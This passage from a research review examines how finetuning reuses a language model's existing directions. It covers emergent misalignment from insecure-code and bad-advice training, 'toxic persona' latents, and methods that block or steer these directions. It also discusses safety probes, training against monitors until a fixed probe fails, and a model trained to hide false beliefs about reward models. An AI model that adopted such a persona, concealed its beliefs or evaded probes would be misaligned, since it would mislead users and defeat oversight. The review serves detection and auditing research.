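This average is well suited to finding a constant shift, because changes that depend on the particular text tend to cancel out. But it may miss a backdoor with a rare trigger, because a vector v that finetuning adds on only one text in a thousand contributes v/1000 to m.

To interpret m, an AI agent uses the logit lens and Patchscope, which inserts a vector into the model's activations on another prompt so that the text that follows gives a clue to the vector's meaning. The agent can then question the finetuned model to refine its guess. Kassem and colleagues compared their results with the best published scores for this method, using a language model to grade how precisely each method identified the purpose of the finetuning. The methods scored about the same on false facts and harmful advice, and both got full marks on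 the secret word. The average shift scored higher on the preference for cats.

A difference autoencoder could miss this kind of shift, even though it trains on the same differences. It adds a constant b to every reconstruction, so b can absorb m and leave no latent to represent it. Anyone who inspected only the latents would then overlook the largest systematic change.

A constant shift could be a new feature, but it seems more likely to be an old topic direction that is now always active. Suppose a model is finetuned on documents about baking, and the logit lens translates its m into "oven", "cake" and "butter". The logit lens uses the unembedding matrix, which narrow finetuning probably changes very little. If that matrix maps m to baking words, then m probably overlaps with directions that promoted those words before finetuning. This would be an extreme case of outcome 2, because the direction's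 triggers would have expanded from texts about baking to all texts.

A simple check would be to compute a difference-of-means direction for baking in the starting model and compare it with m. A cosine near 1 would be strong evidence of reuse. One could also look for a few latents in the starting model's SAE that add up to most of m, and test whether ablating the original baking direction from the finetuned model makes the training domain unreadable.

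Even a high cosine would leave part of m unexplained. A baking direction can show that a model learned something about baking, but it doesn't contain the false claim about preheating the oven to 450°F. If finetuning created a separate direction for the claim, that direction might be in the rest of m, or it might be active only when a prompt mentions ovens and so barely appear in m.

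## Blocking a direction during finetuning: emergent misalignment

Narrow finetuning can shift a model's activations on text unrelated to the training data, and sometimes it also changes how the model responds to that text. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues finetuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code that didn't mention the flaws. The finetuned model then began praising dictators and recommending crimes when asked about things other than code. It gave misaligned answers 20 percent of the time on eight selected questions and 6 percent on a wider set of 48.

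Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment. As a control, they kept the vulnerable code but changed the requests so that the user asked for it as material for a security course. A model finetuned on this version showed little broad misalignment. The code was almost the same in both cases, so learning to write it can't be enough to cause the broader change. The main difference was what the examples implied about the assistant's intentions.

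Emergent misalignment is a good test of reuse because insecure code contains no information about what to say about dictators. If training on insecure code changes what a model says about dictators, the starting model probably already had something that connected the two, such as a representation of the kind of character who would write insecure code and praise dictators. Finetuning would then only need to make that representation active in ordinary conversation (outcome 2).

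The breadth of the misalignment could also be a side effect. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, describes an account in which training changes whatever directions help with the narrow task, and some of these happen to affect unrelated behaviour too. If so, no particular structure has to link the task to that behaviour before finetuning, and blocking one small set of directions during training shouldn't prevent the misalignment.

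### Old latents that become more active

The first evidence for a representation of character was observational. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2025) trained an SAE with 2.1 million latents on a middle layer of GPT-4o's base model, using pretraining text. They then finetuned the chat version of GPT-4o on insecure code and, separately, on wrong advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. Each dataset caused broad misalignment, but matching datasets of correct answers did not.

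They ran the chat model on 44 prompts before and after finetuning, and computed for each latent

increase_j = (average of f_j after finetuning) − (average of f_j before finetuning)

They ranked the latents by this increase, averaged over nine misaligned models. They then steered GPT-4o with each of the top 1,000 latents and, for the promising ones, adjusted the steering strength so that no more than 10 percent of answers became incoherent. Ten latents controlled misalignment especially strongly.

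The most effective latent, which Wang and colleagues named the "toxic persona" latent, was tenth in the original ranking. In pretraining text, it fires most strongly on quotations from morally questionable characters. One top example is a conversation in which two Second World War airmen laugh about shooting at houses. In chat data, it fires on attempts to get around a model's safety training by asking it to play a character without ethics.

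Adding this latent's direction to the original GPT-4o made it answer like a comically evil character, and subtracting it from the finetuned models suppressed their misalignment. The latent's activation had increased more in every misaligned model examined than in any aligned one.

This is good evidence of outcome 2. The SAE learned the latent from the base model, before any of this finetuning, and the original chat model's later layers could already turn the direction into misbehaviour. Finetuning made the latent active on prompts that hadn't activated it before.

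The method couldn't have found a new direction, though, because Wang and colleagues ranked only existing latents from a fixed SAE. They found that no single latent reproduced the whole pattern of misbehaviour in any finetuned model. Steering with the toxic persona latent produced more illegal recommendations but no more factual errors, while steering with a latent for sarcasm and satire did produce factual errors. Different datasets activated different combinations of latents. Obviously wrong advice activated one for sarcasm in fiction, and subtly wrong advice activated one for understatement. The finetuned behaviour therefore seems to involve several old directions, and possibly something the SAE couldn't represent.

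The misalignment was also easy to reverse. Wang and colleagues finetuned the model trained on insecure code again, this time on secure code. After 35 steps of four examples each, only 0.1 percent of its answers were misaligned. Training on correct health advice for the same number of steps reduced misalignment to 0.5 percent, even though that data was unrelated to code.

By the end of this retraining, the model trained on health advice had lost almost all of its broad misalignment, but it still wrote insecure code more often than the model trained on secure code. This suggests that broad misalignment and the habit of writing insecure code are partly separate, and that training on health advice can turn off whatever produces the misalignment. The fast reversal is consistent with finetuning having switched on an existing direction, but training could probably switch off a newly created direction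 just as quickly.

### How similar separately finetuned models are

If finetuning uses a structure already in the starting model, separate runs on different bad data should end up using the same one. *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* (Soligo, Turner and colleagues, 2025) tested this. According to Wang and colleagues' summary, Soligo and colleagues computed a difference-of-means direction from a misaligned model's misaligned and aligned answers. Adding this direction to the aligned model made the model misaligned, and ablating it from many differently trained misaligned models made them more aligned.

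Nadaf measured the agreement between the shifts that finetuning caused in three models' activations. All three models were finetuned from Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a mid-sized chat model, one on bad medical advice, one on risky financial advice and one on dangerous advice about extreme sports. After Nadaf removed a component common to all three, the shifts scored 0.90 on a similarity index. Random adapters of matching size scored 0.11 after the same processing, well above the 0.014 expected for unrelated directions in 5,120 dimensions.

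Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, found much less agreement in Qwen2.5-32B. They computed a difference-of-means direction for each of four datasets and compared them after whitening, which rescales the activation space so that a few directions with very high variance don't dominate. The directions from insecure code and bad medical advice had a cosine of 0.27, and the other five pairs were between 0.03 and 0.12. Whitening lowered the cosine between the financial and sports directions from 0.57 to 0.04. Directions from repeated runs on insecure code had cosines of 0.75 to 0.84 with each other, so noise between runs can't explain the low values.

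These results are hard to compare because Nadaf measured shifts between models, while Drake and Eberstadt measured differences between a model's own answers. But Drake and Eberstadt's ablation test also conflicts with Soligo and colleagues' result. Ablating the medical model's own direction lowered its misalignment from 21.4 to 9.8 percent, while ablating the direction from insecure code had no such effect. So how much misaligned models share seems to depend on the models and on how researchers estimate the directions.

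Even strong agreement between the directions found in different finetuned models wouldn't prove reuse. Models that start from the same weights and train on similar data receive similar updates, so they could also develop similar new directions. Agreement supports reuse only alongside evidence that the starting model already had the direction.

### Tracing the latents to stories about villains

*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) repeated the SAE comparison with a better control in four open chat models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. It compared each model finetuned on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice with one finetuned on good answers from the same domain, so changes that come simply from training on medical questions, for example, should cancel out. The harmful data produced misalignment rates of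 17 to 35 percent.

Most of the latents that changed had no obvious connection to alignment. Among the rest, those that became more active concerned jailbreaks, sarcasm, manipulation and role-play, while those that became less active concerned refusal, empathy and the model's identity as an assistant. Vetter and colleagues steered with around 30 candidate latents per model, and about a fifth of these caused misalignment. Steering with the strongest, in Gemma 3 27B, produced misaligned answers 62 percent of the time, compared with 35 percent after finetuning.

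Random latents from the same pool almost never had this effect. In three of the models, their best misalignment rates averaged between 0.06 and 0.20 percent, compared with 2.2 to 4.6 percent for the selected latents. Steering in general therefore doesn't explain the result.

But how much a latent changed during finetuning didn't predict how well it worked for steering. In Qwen and Gemma 2, the latents best at causing misalignment in an aligned model also failed to remove it from finetuned models across all three domains. A direction that can produce a behaviour isn't necessarily the one that finetuning used to produce it, so steering the starting model provides only part of the evidence for reuse.

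Vetter and colleagues then searched for the kind of text these latents might have come from. The models' pretraining data is secret, so they used a million web documents from an open collection. The latents fired most strongly on stories about villains, domination and characters who choose to do harm. This doesn't establish that such text created the latents. The starting models were all chat models, so training after pretraining could also have shaped them.

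Emergent misalignment didn't reliably occur after finetuning on the documents themselves, but it did occur after finetuning on synthetic questions and answers based on the same content. Perhaps the latents are already active in stories about villains, so the model can learn to write more of these stories without changing how it speaks as an assistant. A harmful answer from the assistant would require the same direction to be active in a new context. Vetter and colleagues suggest that either the question-and-answer format or the phrasing of model-written text makes the difference.

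### Extracting a subspace before any harmful training

These studies found directions by looking at models that were already misaligned, or by seeing which old latents had changed. Nadaf instead extracted a candidate subspace (a few directions and all their combinations) from Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and saved it before testing any misaligned model.

To find it, Nadaf had the model write a response under a neutral system prompt, then ran the model over that response twice. The system prompt described the speaker as dangerously reckless in one run and as careful in the other. The response was identical in both runs, so any difference in the activations had to come from the description of the speaker. Nadaf averaged the differences over the response and kept the four main directions for each of four domains: code, medicine, finance and sports.

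The four subspaces overlapped heavily: on average, 51 percent of the squared length of a vector in one lay within another, compared with 0.08 percent (4/5,120) for random four-dimensional subspaces in 5,120 dimensions. But random subspaces are a weak baseline. When Nadaf used prompts that changed the writing style instead of the speaker's character, the overlap across domains was even higher, at 80 percent. More usefully, the shared character subspace had only 18 percent of its squared length in the shared style subspace, so it mostly represents something other than style.

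Nadaf next finetuned the model on harmful data while projecting the subspace out of the activations at every step, which ablates all of its directions at once. This reduced the share of misaligned answers from 27.7 percent to zero, with no misaligned answers on any of 83 groups of prompts. Projecting out a random subspace with the same number of dimensions left the rate at 27.5 percent.

The reverse experiment added the same vector to the original model, which had not been trained on the harmful data. As more of the vector was added, the share of misaligned answers rose from 0 to 0.3, 5.6, 19.8 and 45.4 percent, while at least 98 percent of responses remained coherent. A random vector of the same length caused no misalignment at any of these strengths. At the highest strength, the original model with the vector added was more misaligned than the finetuned model on seven of the eight standard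 questions.

Together, these experiments are some of the strongest evidence that finetuning reuses a model's existing directions. Before finetuning, the model's activations varied along the subspace depending on who was speaking, and its later layers could turn activations in the subspace into misaligned answers. Finetuning didn't produce misalignment when the subspace was blocked.

### What the projection may have removed

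The projection also stopped the model from learning the narrow task. Its score for following the harmful training data fell from 0.902 to 0.000. Nadaf measured this score on the same alignment scale as the broad misalignment, so the two results aren't independent, but the model evidently didn't learn to give bad answers even in the domain it was trained on. Without that narrow behaviour, there was nothing to spread to other subjects, so the experiment doesn't isolate the step from narrow to broad misbehaviour. It does show that the subspace is needed for learning to behave badly under this method.

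Nadaf points out that giving reckless advice in one domain may itself depend on representing a reckless speaker. If so, we would expect the collapse if finetuning reuses existing directions. Alternatively, the projection could have removed the model's ability to represent any unusual character. Nadaf didn't test whether the projected model could still play a villain on request, which would help separate these possibilities.

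The random control also has a weakness. A random subspace with so few dimensions contains well under 1 percent of a typical activation vector's squared length, while the character subspace may contain much more. Removing the character subspace could therefore disturb the model more, regardless of what the subspace represents. A better control would remove a different subspace that contains the same share of the squared length. General damage to the model seems unlikely, though, since average coherence rose from 86 to 96 out of 100. The character subspace also overlapped considerably with a direction for the model's usual assistant character, but misalignment still stayed at zero when Nadaf removed only the part of the subspace perpendicular to that direction.

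Projecting the subspace out after finetuning, while the misaligned model was answering questions, was much less effective, removing 36 percent of the misalignment (95 percent confidence interval 17 to 52 percent). Drake and Eberstadt similarly found that ablation removed about half. Either the misalignment also depends on other directions, some of which could be new, or projecting out a subspace is less effective after finetuning.

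Nadaf also removed the subspace from the weight gradients and found no effect on misalignment. The misalignment rate was 26.6 percent with this filter and 26.7 percent without it, and the filtered model still learned most of the narrow task. In this experiment, training changed only the two kinds of matrix that write to the residual stream, and the filter prevented their updates from writing along the subspace.

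A likely explanation is that the updates reached the subspace indirectly. An update in an early layer can write along some other direction, and the original weights of later layers may convert that input into output along the character subspace. Consistent with this, only 0.3 percent of the weight change in the misaligned models, measured by squared size, lay along the subspace. So a finetuned model can use an existing direction heavily even when hardly any of its weight change lies along that direction.

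All of this evidence comes from one author's experiments on one model, and the educational control didn't work in them. When Nadaf finetuned the model on Betley and colleagues' data, insecure code led to misaligned answers 1.8 to 5.2 percent of the time, and the educational version led to them 4.5 to 8.0 percent of the time.

Nadaf measured how much the first training step would favour misaligned answers over aligned ones, and did find a difference between the two datasets. Insecure code had the larger effect on 69 percent of prompt groups, but the difference was only about 7 percent as large as the effect the two datasets shared, and harmless chat data had a larger effect than either. This is weak evidence that the model infers its own character from the intent behind the examples.

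### Whether the base model had it

Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct had already been through chat training, so Nadaf's results show that the subspace existed before the harmful finetuning, but not that it came from pretraining. Chat training could have created it by teaching the model to distinguish acceptable from unacceptable behaviour. Repeating the extraction on the base model would help determine whether it did.

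The OpenAI study supports the view that GPT-4o's toxic persona latent predates finetuning, because the study's SAE learned it from the base model. Drake and Eberstadt tested a direction from misaligned finetuned models on the base version of Qwen2.5-32B. Projecting the base model's activations onto this direction distinguished misaligned from aligned responses with a score of 0.89, where 0.5 is chance. Directions from other training runs scored between 0.84 and 0.93, and shuffling the labels reduced the score to chance.

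The base model can therefore represent the distinction when it reads such responses. It is less clear whether the direction affects what the base model writes. In one experiment, steering along it mainly made the text incoherent. In another, with recalibrated steering strengths, the base model produced misaligned answers, while two instruction-tuned models were resistant to the steering. As with refusal, the pretraining data may have included text written by chat models, so Drake and Eberstadt claim only that the direction predates the model's own later training.

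### Removing a direction and steering away from it

Casademunt, Juang and colleagues (2025) developed concept ablation finetuning before Nadaf's work. The method projects unwanted directions out of the activations during training but not during evaluation. Drake and Eberstadt report that it reduced misalignment from insecure code about tenfold in a 32-billion-parameter Qwen coding model and about sixfold in a Mistral model. The directions came from comparing a starting model with a version that was already misaligned, so the method can show that training relies on a direction, but not that the direction existed before finetuning.

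Drake and Eberstadt used the same operation with a single persona direction while training LoRA adapters on insecure code in Qwen2.5-32B. The model gave misaligned answers 1.6 percent of the time, compared with 4.4 percent when they removed a random direction. Unlike in Nadaf's experiment, the model largely kept the narrow skill, writing insecure code 8.0 percent of the time, compared with 10.4 percent for the random control. This was a single training run and the rates were low, but it is better evidence than Nadaf's that the direction matters for the spread of misbehaviour and not only for learning the task.

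Steering away from the direction during training had the opposite effect. Drake and Eberstadt finetuned all the weights of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on bad medical advice while subtracting a multiple of the persona direction from its activations. Misalignment rose from 24.2 to 49.7 percent, averaged over three training runs. Subtracting random vectors of the same length gave misalignment rates of 15.5 to 19.4 percent, at or below the level without steering.

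The difference between projection and steering probably arises because the model can learn to cancel out steering but not projection. Suppose the training loss is lowest when the activity along the direction is a. If the experimenter subtracts s at every step, the model can still reach a by producing a + s. When the subtraction stops after training, the activity is a + s, which is higher than it would have been without steering. Projection sets the activity to zero whatever the model produces, so producing more doesn't lower the loss.

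By the same reasoning, adding s during training should leave the model with a − s. Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025) did this and found that it kept models from acquiring unwanted traits. This reasoning would also explain why Drake and Eberstadt couldn't produce misalignment by steering a model towards the persona while training it on code.

Drake and Eberstadt take the increase to mean that misalignment from medical advice depends on the persona direction. That may be right, but a model might compensate for any constant disturbance, because its later layers were trained on the original activations. It would then have extra activity along the persona direction even if the medical task didn't require that direction, and the extra activity would cause misalignment just as ordinary steering does. Training on good medical advice with the same subtraction would test this. If the model still became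 misaligned, the increase would be due to compensation and wouldn't show that learning bad advice requires the direction.

### Learning the task by another route

If blocking a direction prevents misalignment, then misalignment in that training run depended on the direction. A different training method or a longer run might produce misalignment without that direction.

Training method alone made a large difference in Qwen2.5-32B. Drake and Eberstadt finetuned it on the same insecure code using LoRA at several ranks and using full finetuning. They then measured the cosine between the resulting shift in activations and the persona direction:

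| Training | Misaligned answers | Cosine with the persona direction |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA, rank 1 | 10.4% | 0.17 |
| LoRA, rank 32 | 5.1% | 0.11 |
| LoRA, rank 64 | 1.3% | 0.05 |
| Full finetuning | 0.3% | −0.10 |

Full finetuning taught the model to write insecure code without making it broadly misaligned or moving it towards the persona. Drake and Eberstadt suggest that a low-rank adapter uses the persona as a shortcut because it has too little capacity to learn the task separately, while full finetuning can build a dedicated circuit for insecure code. If so, whether finetuning reuses a direction or builds something new depends partly on how many weights it can change.

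The cosines are small, though. Even at rank 1, only about 3 percent of the shift's squared length lies along the persona direction, and nobody has shown what the rest represents. The movement away from the persona was about as large after full finetuning on secure code, so it isn't specific to the harmful task. A dedicated circuit could be made of new connections between old directions, as in the circuits whose edges changed more than their components.

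The pattern doesn't hold for every model or dataset. Full finetuning on bad medical advice made the same Qwen model misaligned about 22 percent of the time, and full finetuning on insecure code caused broad misalignment in GPT-4o. The 7- and 14-billion-parameter Qwen models stayed at or below about 2 percent at every LoRA rank.

A longer training run can also find a way around a block. Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, finetuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on harmful data while penalising 20 SAE latents at layer 20 of 32. They had chosen latents that could cause misalignment in the starting model and reduce it in a misaligned one. For latents that misaligned finetuning strengthens, the added loss is

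λ × average over tokens of Σ_j max(0, z_j − z_j,start)²

where z_j is the latent's activation in the model during training and z_j,start is its activation in the starting model. A matching term covers latents that misaligned finetuning weakens. The penalty applies only when a latent moves in the harmful direction, so the model remains free to change in other ways.

A strong penalty reduced misalignment by an average of 93 percent across six kinds of harmful data, after one pass through each. The model still learned the narrow task, which in most cases was giving bad advice in one domain, almost as well as it did without the penalty. In contrast to Nadaf's result, this shows that a model can learn to give bad advice without strengthening the latents most responsible for broad misalignment.

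With more passes through the data, the misalignment gradually returned, even under strong penalties. To test whether the layers above the penalty were responsible, Ustaomeroglu and Qu froze layers 21 to 32, but the misalignment still returned. They then replaced the misaligned model's activations at layer 20 with the starting model's as it generated each token, and the misalignment disappeared. The relevant information must therefore have passed through layer 20 along directions the penalty didn't cover.

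They repeated their search on this model and found other latents in the same layer that could control misalignment. Penalising these along with the original 20 kept misalignment lower during long training, but didn't show that the list was complete. Nadaf reports that misalignment didn't return in a second pass under projection, a stricter constraint than a penalty, but a second pass is still a fairly short test.

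The replacement route also seems to consist at least partly of old directions. The additional latents belong to the same fixed SAE, and the search tests whether steering the starting model along them causes misalignment, so the starting model's later layers could already respond to them. But with any fixed dictionary, a new direction could activate old latents and look like reuse.

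## What the answer changes for monitoring and auditing

A company that deploys a language model may have built tools around it, such as probes that flag harmful requests or a dictionary of labelled latents. When a finetuned version replaces the model, the company has to decide whether to rebuild those tools. It would also like to know beforehand how training will change the model, and an outside auditor may need to find a change that nobody has described. The difficulty of each task depends on what finetuning changed:

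| What changed | Tools from the starting model | Forecast before training | Search for an unknown change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strength (outcome 1) | Probes and labels hold, but thresholds need resetting | Possible, since the direction already exists | The direction is more or less active on the same texts |
| Triggers (outcome 2) | Probes still read the direction, but labels describe the old triggers | Possible, if the training data activate the direction | An old latent fires on unfamiliar texts, and a count of new latents misses it |
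| Effects (outcome 3) | Probes give the same reading, but the resulting behaviour differs | Difficult, because steering the starting model doesn't show the effect | Activations at that layer look the same, so the auditor has to steer both models or compare outputs |
| The direction itself (outcome 4) | Probes may lose accuracy, and refitting them helps | Partly possible, from the old directions in the mix | A latent's two decoder vectors point different ways |
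| New information (outcome 5) | No old probe or label covers it | No vector exists to compare the data with | A model-only latent may appear, if the auditor's texts activate it |

### Probes trained on the starting model

*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) tested whether probes for harmful requests still work after finetuning. For each of four base models, Tsatsos fitted a probe to the activations at one layer, using 450 prompts from XSTest. The safe and unsafe prompts in XSTest share alarming words, such as "kill" in a question about killing a Python process and in one about killing a person. Tsatsos then applied each probe, unchanged, to two finetuned versions of its base model: a reasoning model distilled from R1 and the developer's own chat model.

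The score, AUC, is the probability that a probe ranks a random unsafe prompt above a random safe one, so 0.5 is chance. The probes scored 0.88 to 0.93 on the base models. The score changed by −0.011 to +0.010 on the distilled models and by −0.006 to +0.027 on the chat models. On a second set of prompts, from the OR-Bench benchmark, it changed by −0.015 to +0.053.

The probes worked even though the direction from safe to unsafe prompts had rotated by 30 to 35 degrees in the distilled models and 17 to 34 degrees in the chat models. A probe's score is w·x + b, where x is the activation vector and w the probe's weights, so only movement along w affects it. If the activations had the same spread in every direction for both groups of prompts, and a rotation by θ were the only change, the probe would keep cos θ of the separation between the groups. At 35 degrees that is 82 percent, which would lower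 an AUC of 0.92 only to about 0.88. The probes kept 88 to 98 percent of the separation in the distilled models, probably because part of the rotation was perpendicular to w.

Tsatsos also built 38 control directions from labels unrelated to safety, such as whether a prompt starts with "How", and distillation rotated them about as much as the safety direction. Ward and colleagues extracted backtracking vectors from one of the same pairs of models. The cosine between those vectors is 0.74, an angle of 42 degrees, compared with 35 degrees for the safety direction in that pair. The comparison is rough because Tsatsos rescaled the coordinates before measuring angles, but 0.74 seems no higher than an arbitrary contrast would give, so the evidence that finetuning reused the backtracking direction has to come from steering.

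After finetuning, a probe can rank prompts as well as before and still flag too many harmless ones. If finetuning adds the same vector m to every activation, the scores of a linear probe with weights w all shift by w·m. This preserves the ranking but can push prompts across a fixed threshold. At their default threshold, the probes flagged 29 to 42 percent of OR-Bench's harmless but dangerous-sounding prompts on the base models, and 38 to 68 percent on the distilled models.

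These false alarms suggest that the probes respond partly to how dangerous a prompt sounds. A classifier given only the text scored 0.64 on OR-Bench, compared with 0.67 to 0.84 for the probes on the base models. Some of what survived finetuning may therefore be a representation of wording, which finetuning was unlikely to change much.

Probes also held up under narrower training. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) retrained a probe on 30 versions of a model, each finetuned to play a different persona, and found a cosine similarity of about 0.97 between the retrained and original probes. Training a model against its own monitor is more dangerous. In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), this training shifted the activations until a fixed probe failed, although a newly fitted probe could still detect harmfulness.

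### A surviving direction with a misleading label

Someone chooses the examples that define a probe before it is trained, but a latent gets its label after training, when a person or a language model reads the texts that activate it most. The label describes what activates the latent in the model that processed those texts. Finetuning can change what activates the latent, and so make the label wrong, even if the direction stays the same.

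Suppose a base model's SAE has a latent labelled "legal proceedings" because it fires on courtroom dialogue. After chat-tuning, it also fires on requests for bomb-making instructions and helps produce a refusal. An auditor who saw "legal proceedings" fire on a chemistry question would probably ignore it. Galichin and colleagues found a similar change in Gemma 2 2B. Some latents stood out on harmful instructions in the chat model but not in the base model, and they helped control refusal. The base model's SAE still reconstructed the chat model's activations fairly well, so good reconstruction doesn't show that the labels are still accurate.

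*A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* looked up existing explanations in Neuronpedia, a public catalogue, for the latents that finetuning had disturbed, including those whose activity flipped most often. The explanations are a reasonable guide to what those latents responded to before finetuning. But a latent that flips often probably responds to different inputs now, so its old label is an especially unreliable description of what it currently does.

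A label can also stay accurate while the latent's activity becomes more worrying. The toxic persona latent in GPT-4o's base model fires on quotations from unpleasant characters, which are harmless in a novel. If the same latent is active while a finetuned assistant answers a question about car repairs, the assistant may be speaking as such a character. It is harder to notice when finetuning changes what a direction does. A monitor that measures the backtracking direction could give similar readings for both Llama models, although the direction only causes backtracking in the distilled one.

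An auditor can update a label by collecting the texts that most activate the latent in the finetuned model, then steering that model with the latent to see its effect. Neither step requires a new dictionary. Checking tens of thousands of latents would take a lot of work, so it makes sense to start with those whose activity changed most. However, Vetter and colleagues found that the size of the change poorly predicted which latents control behaviour.

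### Forecasting a change before training

In Nadaf's experiments, projecting out the persona subspace after training removed only about a third of the misalignment, so a warning before training would be valuable. Persona vectors, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025, are one attempt to provide that warning. Each vector is a direction for a trait, such as sycophancy or evil.

*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) describes how to extract a persona vector. The model answers the same questions under two prompts, one that brings out the trait and one that suppresses it. A judge model scores each answer from 0 to 100 for the trait and for coherence, and the experimenter keeps only the answers that pass both tests. The persona vector is the difference between the model's mean activations on the two sets of answers, averaged over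 their tokens.

According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), projecting the activation at a prompt's last token onto a trait's persona vector predicts how strongly the answer will show that trait. Developers can also use persona vectors to screen training data. Finetuning makes the answers in a dataset more probable, so if the starting model's activations on those answers lie far along the sycophancy vector, the finetuned model may well become more sycophantic. Chen and colleagues also used persona vectors for the preventive steering described earlier, adding them during training so that the model doesn't need to shift along them to fit the data.

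These uses all require the direction to exist before finetuning. Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted vectors for four traits at 17 points in the pretraining of OLMo 3 7B. Vectors from as early as 0.22 percent of the way through pretraining could steer the finished chat model. They conclude that finetuning only strengthens or weakens these directions (outcome 1), but successful steering can't show that finetuning left the directions otherwise unchanged. The earliest vectors had a cosine of about 0.3 with those from the end of pretraining, so a vector can steer the model even when only about 9 percent of its squared length lies along the later vector.

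Nadaf tested a forecast based on the first training step. For each test question, the predicted change is

∇M·u

where M is the log-probability of a misaligned answer minus that of an aligned one, ∇M is its gradient with respect to the weights, and u is the direction of the first update. The prediction had a correlation of 0.77 to 0.80 with how much M actually changed over as many as 375 steps. Most of this came from some questions being easier to shift than others under either dataset, and training on the educational version of the insecure code also moved answers towards misalignment. The forecast is therefore better at identifying sensitive questions than dangerous datasets.

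Side effects on other traits are also hard to predict. *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (Hunter, Terry and colleagues, 2026) finetuned three models on 50 examples of one trait at a time and measured the effect on the other 23 traits in its set. The best predictor was the effect of the same training on the other models, with a rank correlation of 0.71. The effect of asking for the trait in a system prompt had a correlation of 0.58, and forecasts by Claude Opus 5.5 reached about 0.35.

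The side effects of system prompts partly match those of finetuning. This is some evidence that finetuning reuses existing directions, because a prompt doesn't change the weights and can only draw on links between traits that the model already has. But much remains unexplained. Training for cooperation made models more willing to comply with harmful requests, the opposite of what Hunter and colleagues expected from human psychology.

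A forecast also needs a control run, because some traits change under any training. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) finetuned models on data with no intended preference for any animal, and the probabilities of particular animals still changed. Probabilities that started higher fluctuated more.

Monitoring a model during training is easier than forecasting the result. Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, extracted seven directions from each starting model, for traits such as honesty and power-seeking. At every checkpoint they averaged the activations over 115 neutral prompts and computed, for each direction d of length 1,

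change = (h̄_checkpoint − h̄_start)·d

They then fitted a model that predicts the rate of misaligned answers from the seven changes. On three datasets not used for fitting, it missed 1.8 percent of the checkpoints with more than 6 percent misaligned answers and falsely flagged 2 percent of the others. The low false alarm rate was fairly easy to achieve, because one of the three datasets caused little movement and probably supplied about three fifths of the safe checkpoints. In another experiment, harmless finetuning also moved activations substantially, but the pattern across the seven directions still distinguished it from harmful finetuning. Nghiem and colleagues warn that the predictor may need recalibrating for a new model or training method.

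A projection can't predict a behaviour that has no direction before training. The extraction method needs the starting model to write answers that show the trait. Moskvoretskii and colleagues couldn't build vectors from the earliest checkpoints because the model's output wasn't coherent enough or didn't express the trait. A company's private rule for sorting its products poses the same problem, because a model that doesn't know the rule can't write answers that follow it. The company could project its training data onto existing vectors for products or confidence, but that would predict at most a change of topic or tone.

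Finetuning can give an existing direction a new effect, which can cause a different error. Someone who steered base Llama along its backtracking direction would see no backtracking, and might wrongly conclude that training data that activate this direction would have no effect on the model. Nadaf's forecast doesn't need a vector, but it needs examples of misaligned answers, so anyone using it must already know which behaviour to test for.

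### Finding a change nobody has described

An auditor with no particular behaviour in mind can compare the two models' answers to the same prompts. *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) tested two methods for this on 1,000 prompts from real users. In the simpler method, a language model lists the differences between each pair of answers, a clustering algorithm groups similar differences, and the language model summarises each group as a hypothesis. The other method runs both sets of answers through Llama 3.3 70B and looks for SAE latents that fire more often on one set. A judge model then tested the hypotheses from both methods on 500 new prompts.

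The two methods were about equally accurate. When used to compare two versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, both showed that the preview version used more tables than the stable one. Direct counts confirmed this, with tables in 13.9 percent of the preview's answers and 0.7 percent of the stable version's. The language-model method described the difference as more use of tables to organise information, while the SAE method described it as more pipe and hyphen characters. Only the SAE method explicitly reported that the preview used more mathematical notation.

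This compares two ways to describe text. The SAE belonged to a third model that read the finished answers, so neither method examined the internals of the models being compared. Both also missed the behaviour planted in a Gemma model finetuned to assume its user was female. They detected that its answers had become shorter and less detailed, but the assumption itself rarely showed in the text. Kempf and colleagues think access to the model's internals might have revealed it. One sign would be an existing direction for gender that had become active on prompts containing no clue about the user's gender (outcome 2).

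Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, use more information than the answers alone but still don't need the models' internals. They compare logits, the scores that a model gives to every possible next token:

Δ(v, x) = logit_finetuned(v | x) − logit_start(v | x)

Here v is a token and x is the text so far. The recommended settings use the first 30 tokens of 1,000 ordinary web texts. At each position, the method lists the 100 tokens whose scores rose most, then finds the tokens that appear in the most lists. After finetuning on documents about baking, the score for "cake" can rise even in texts about other subjects.

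Kocher and colleagues compared Diff Mining with the average activation shift, the method that *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* used. It found more relevant tokens and helped an AI agent identify the purpose of the finetuning more accurately. It kept this advantage when the training mixture contained twice as much ordinary text as finetuning text. Access to activations therefore doesn't guarantee a better audit.

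A harder test used a version of Llama 3.3 70B that other researchers had trained to hold 52 false beliefs about what reward models prefer, and then to hide them. One pass of Diff Mining found tokens related to at least a third of the beliefs. "Chocolate", for example, matched the belief that reward models favour recipes with chocolate. But Kocher and colleagues already had the list of beliefs to match tokens against. An auditor without the list who saw "decimal" would have a topic to investigate, but would still have to discover the belief that reward models prefer numbers with a decimal place.

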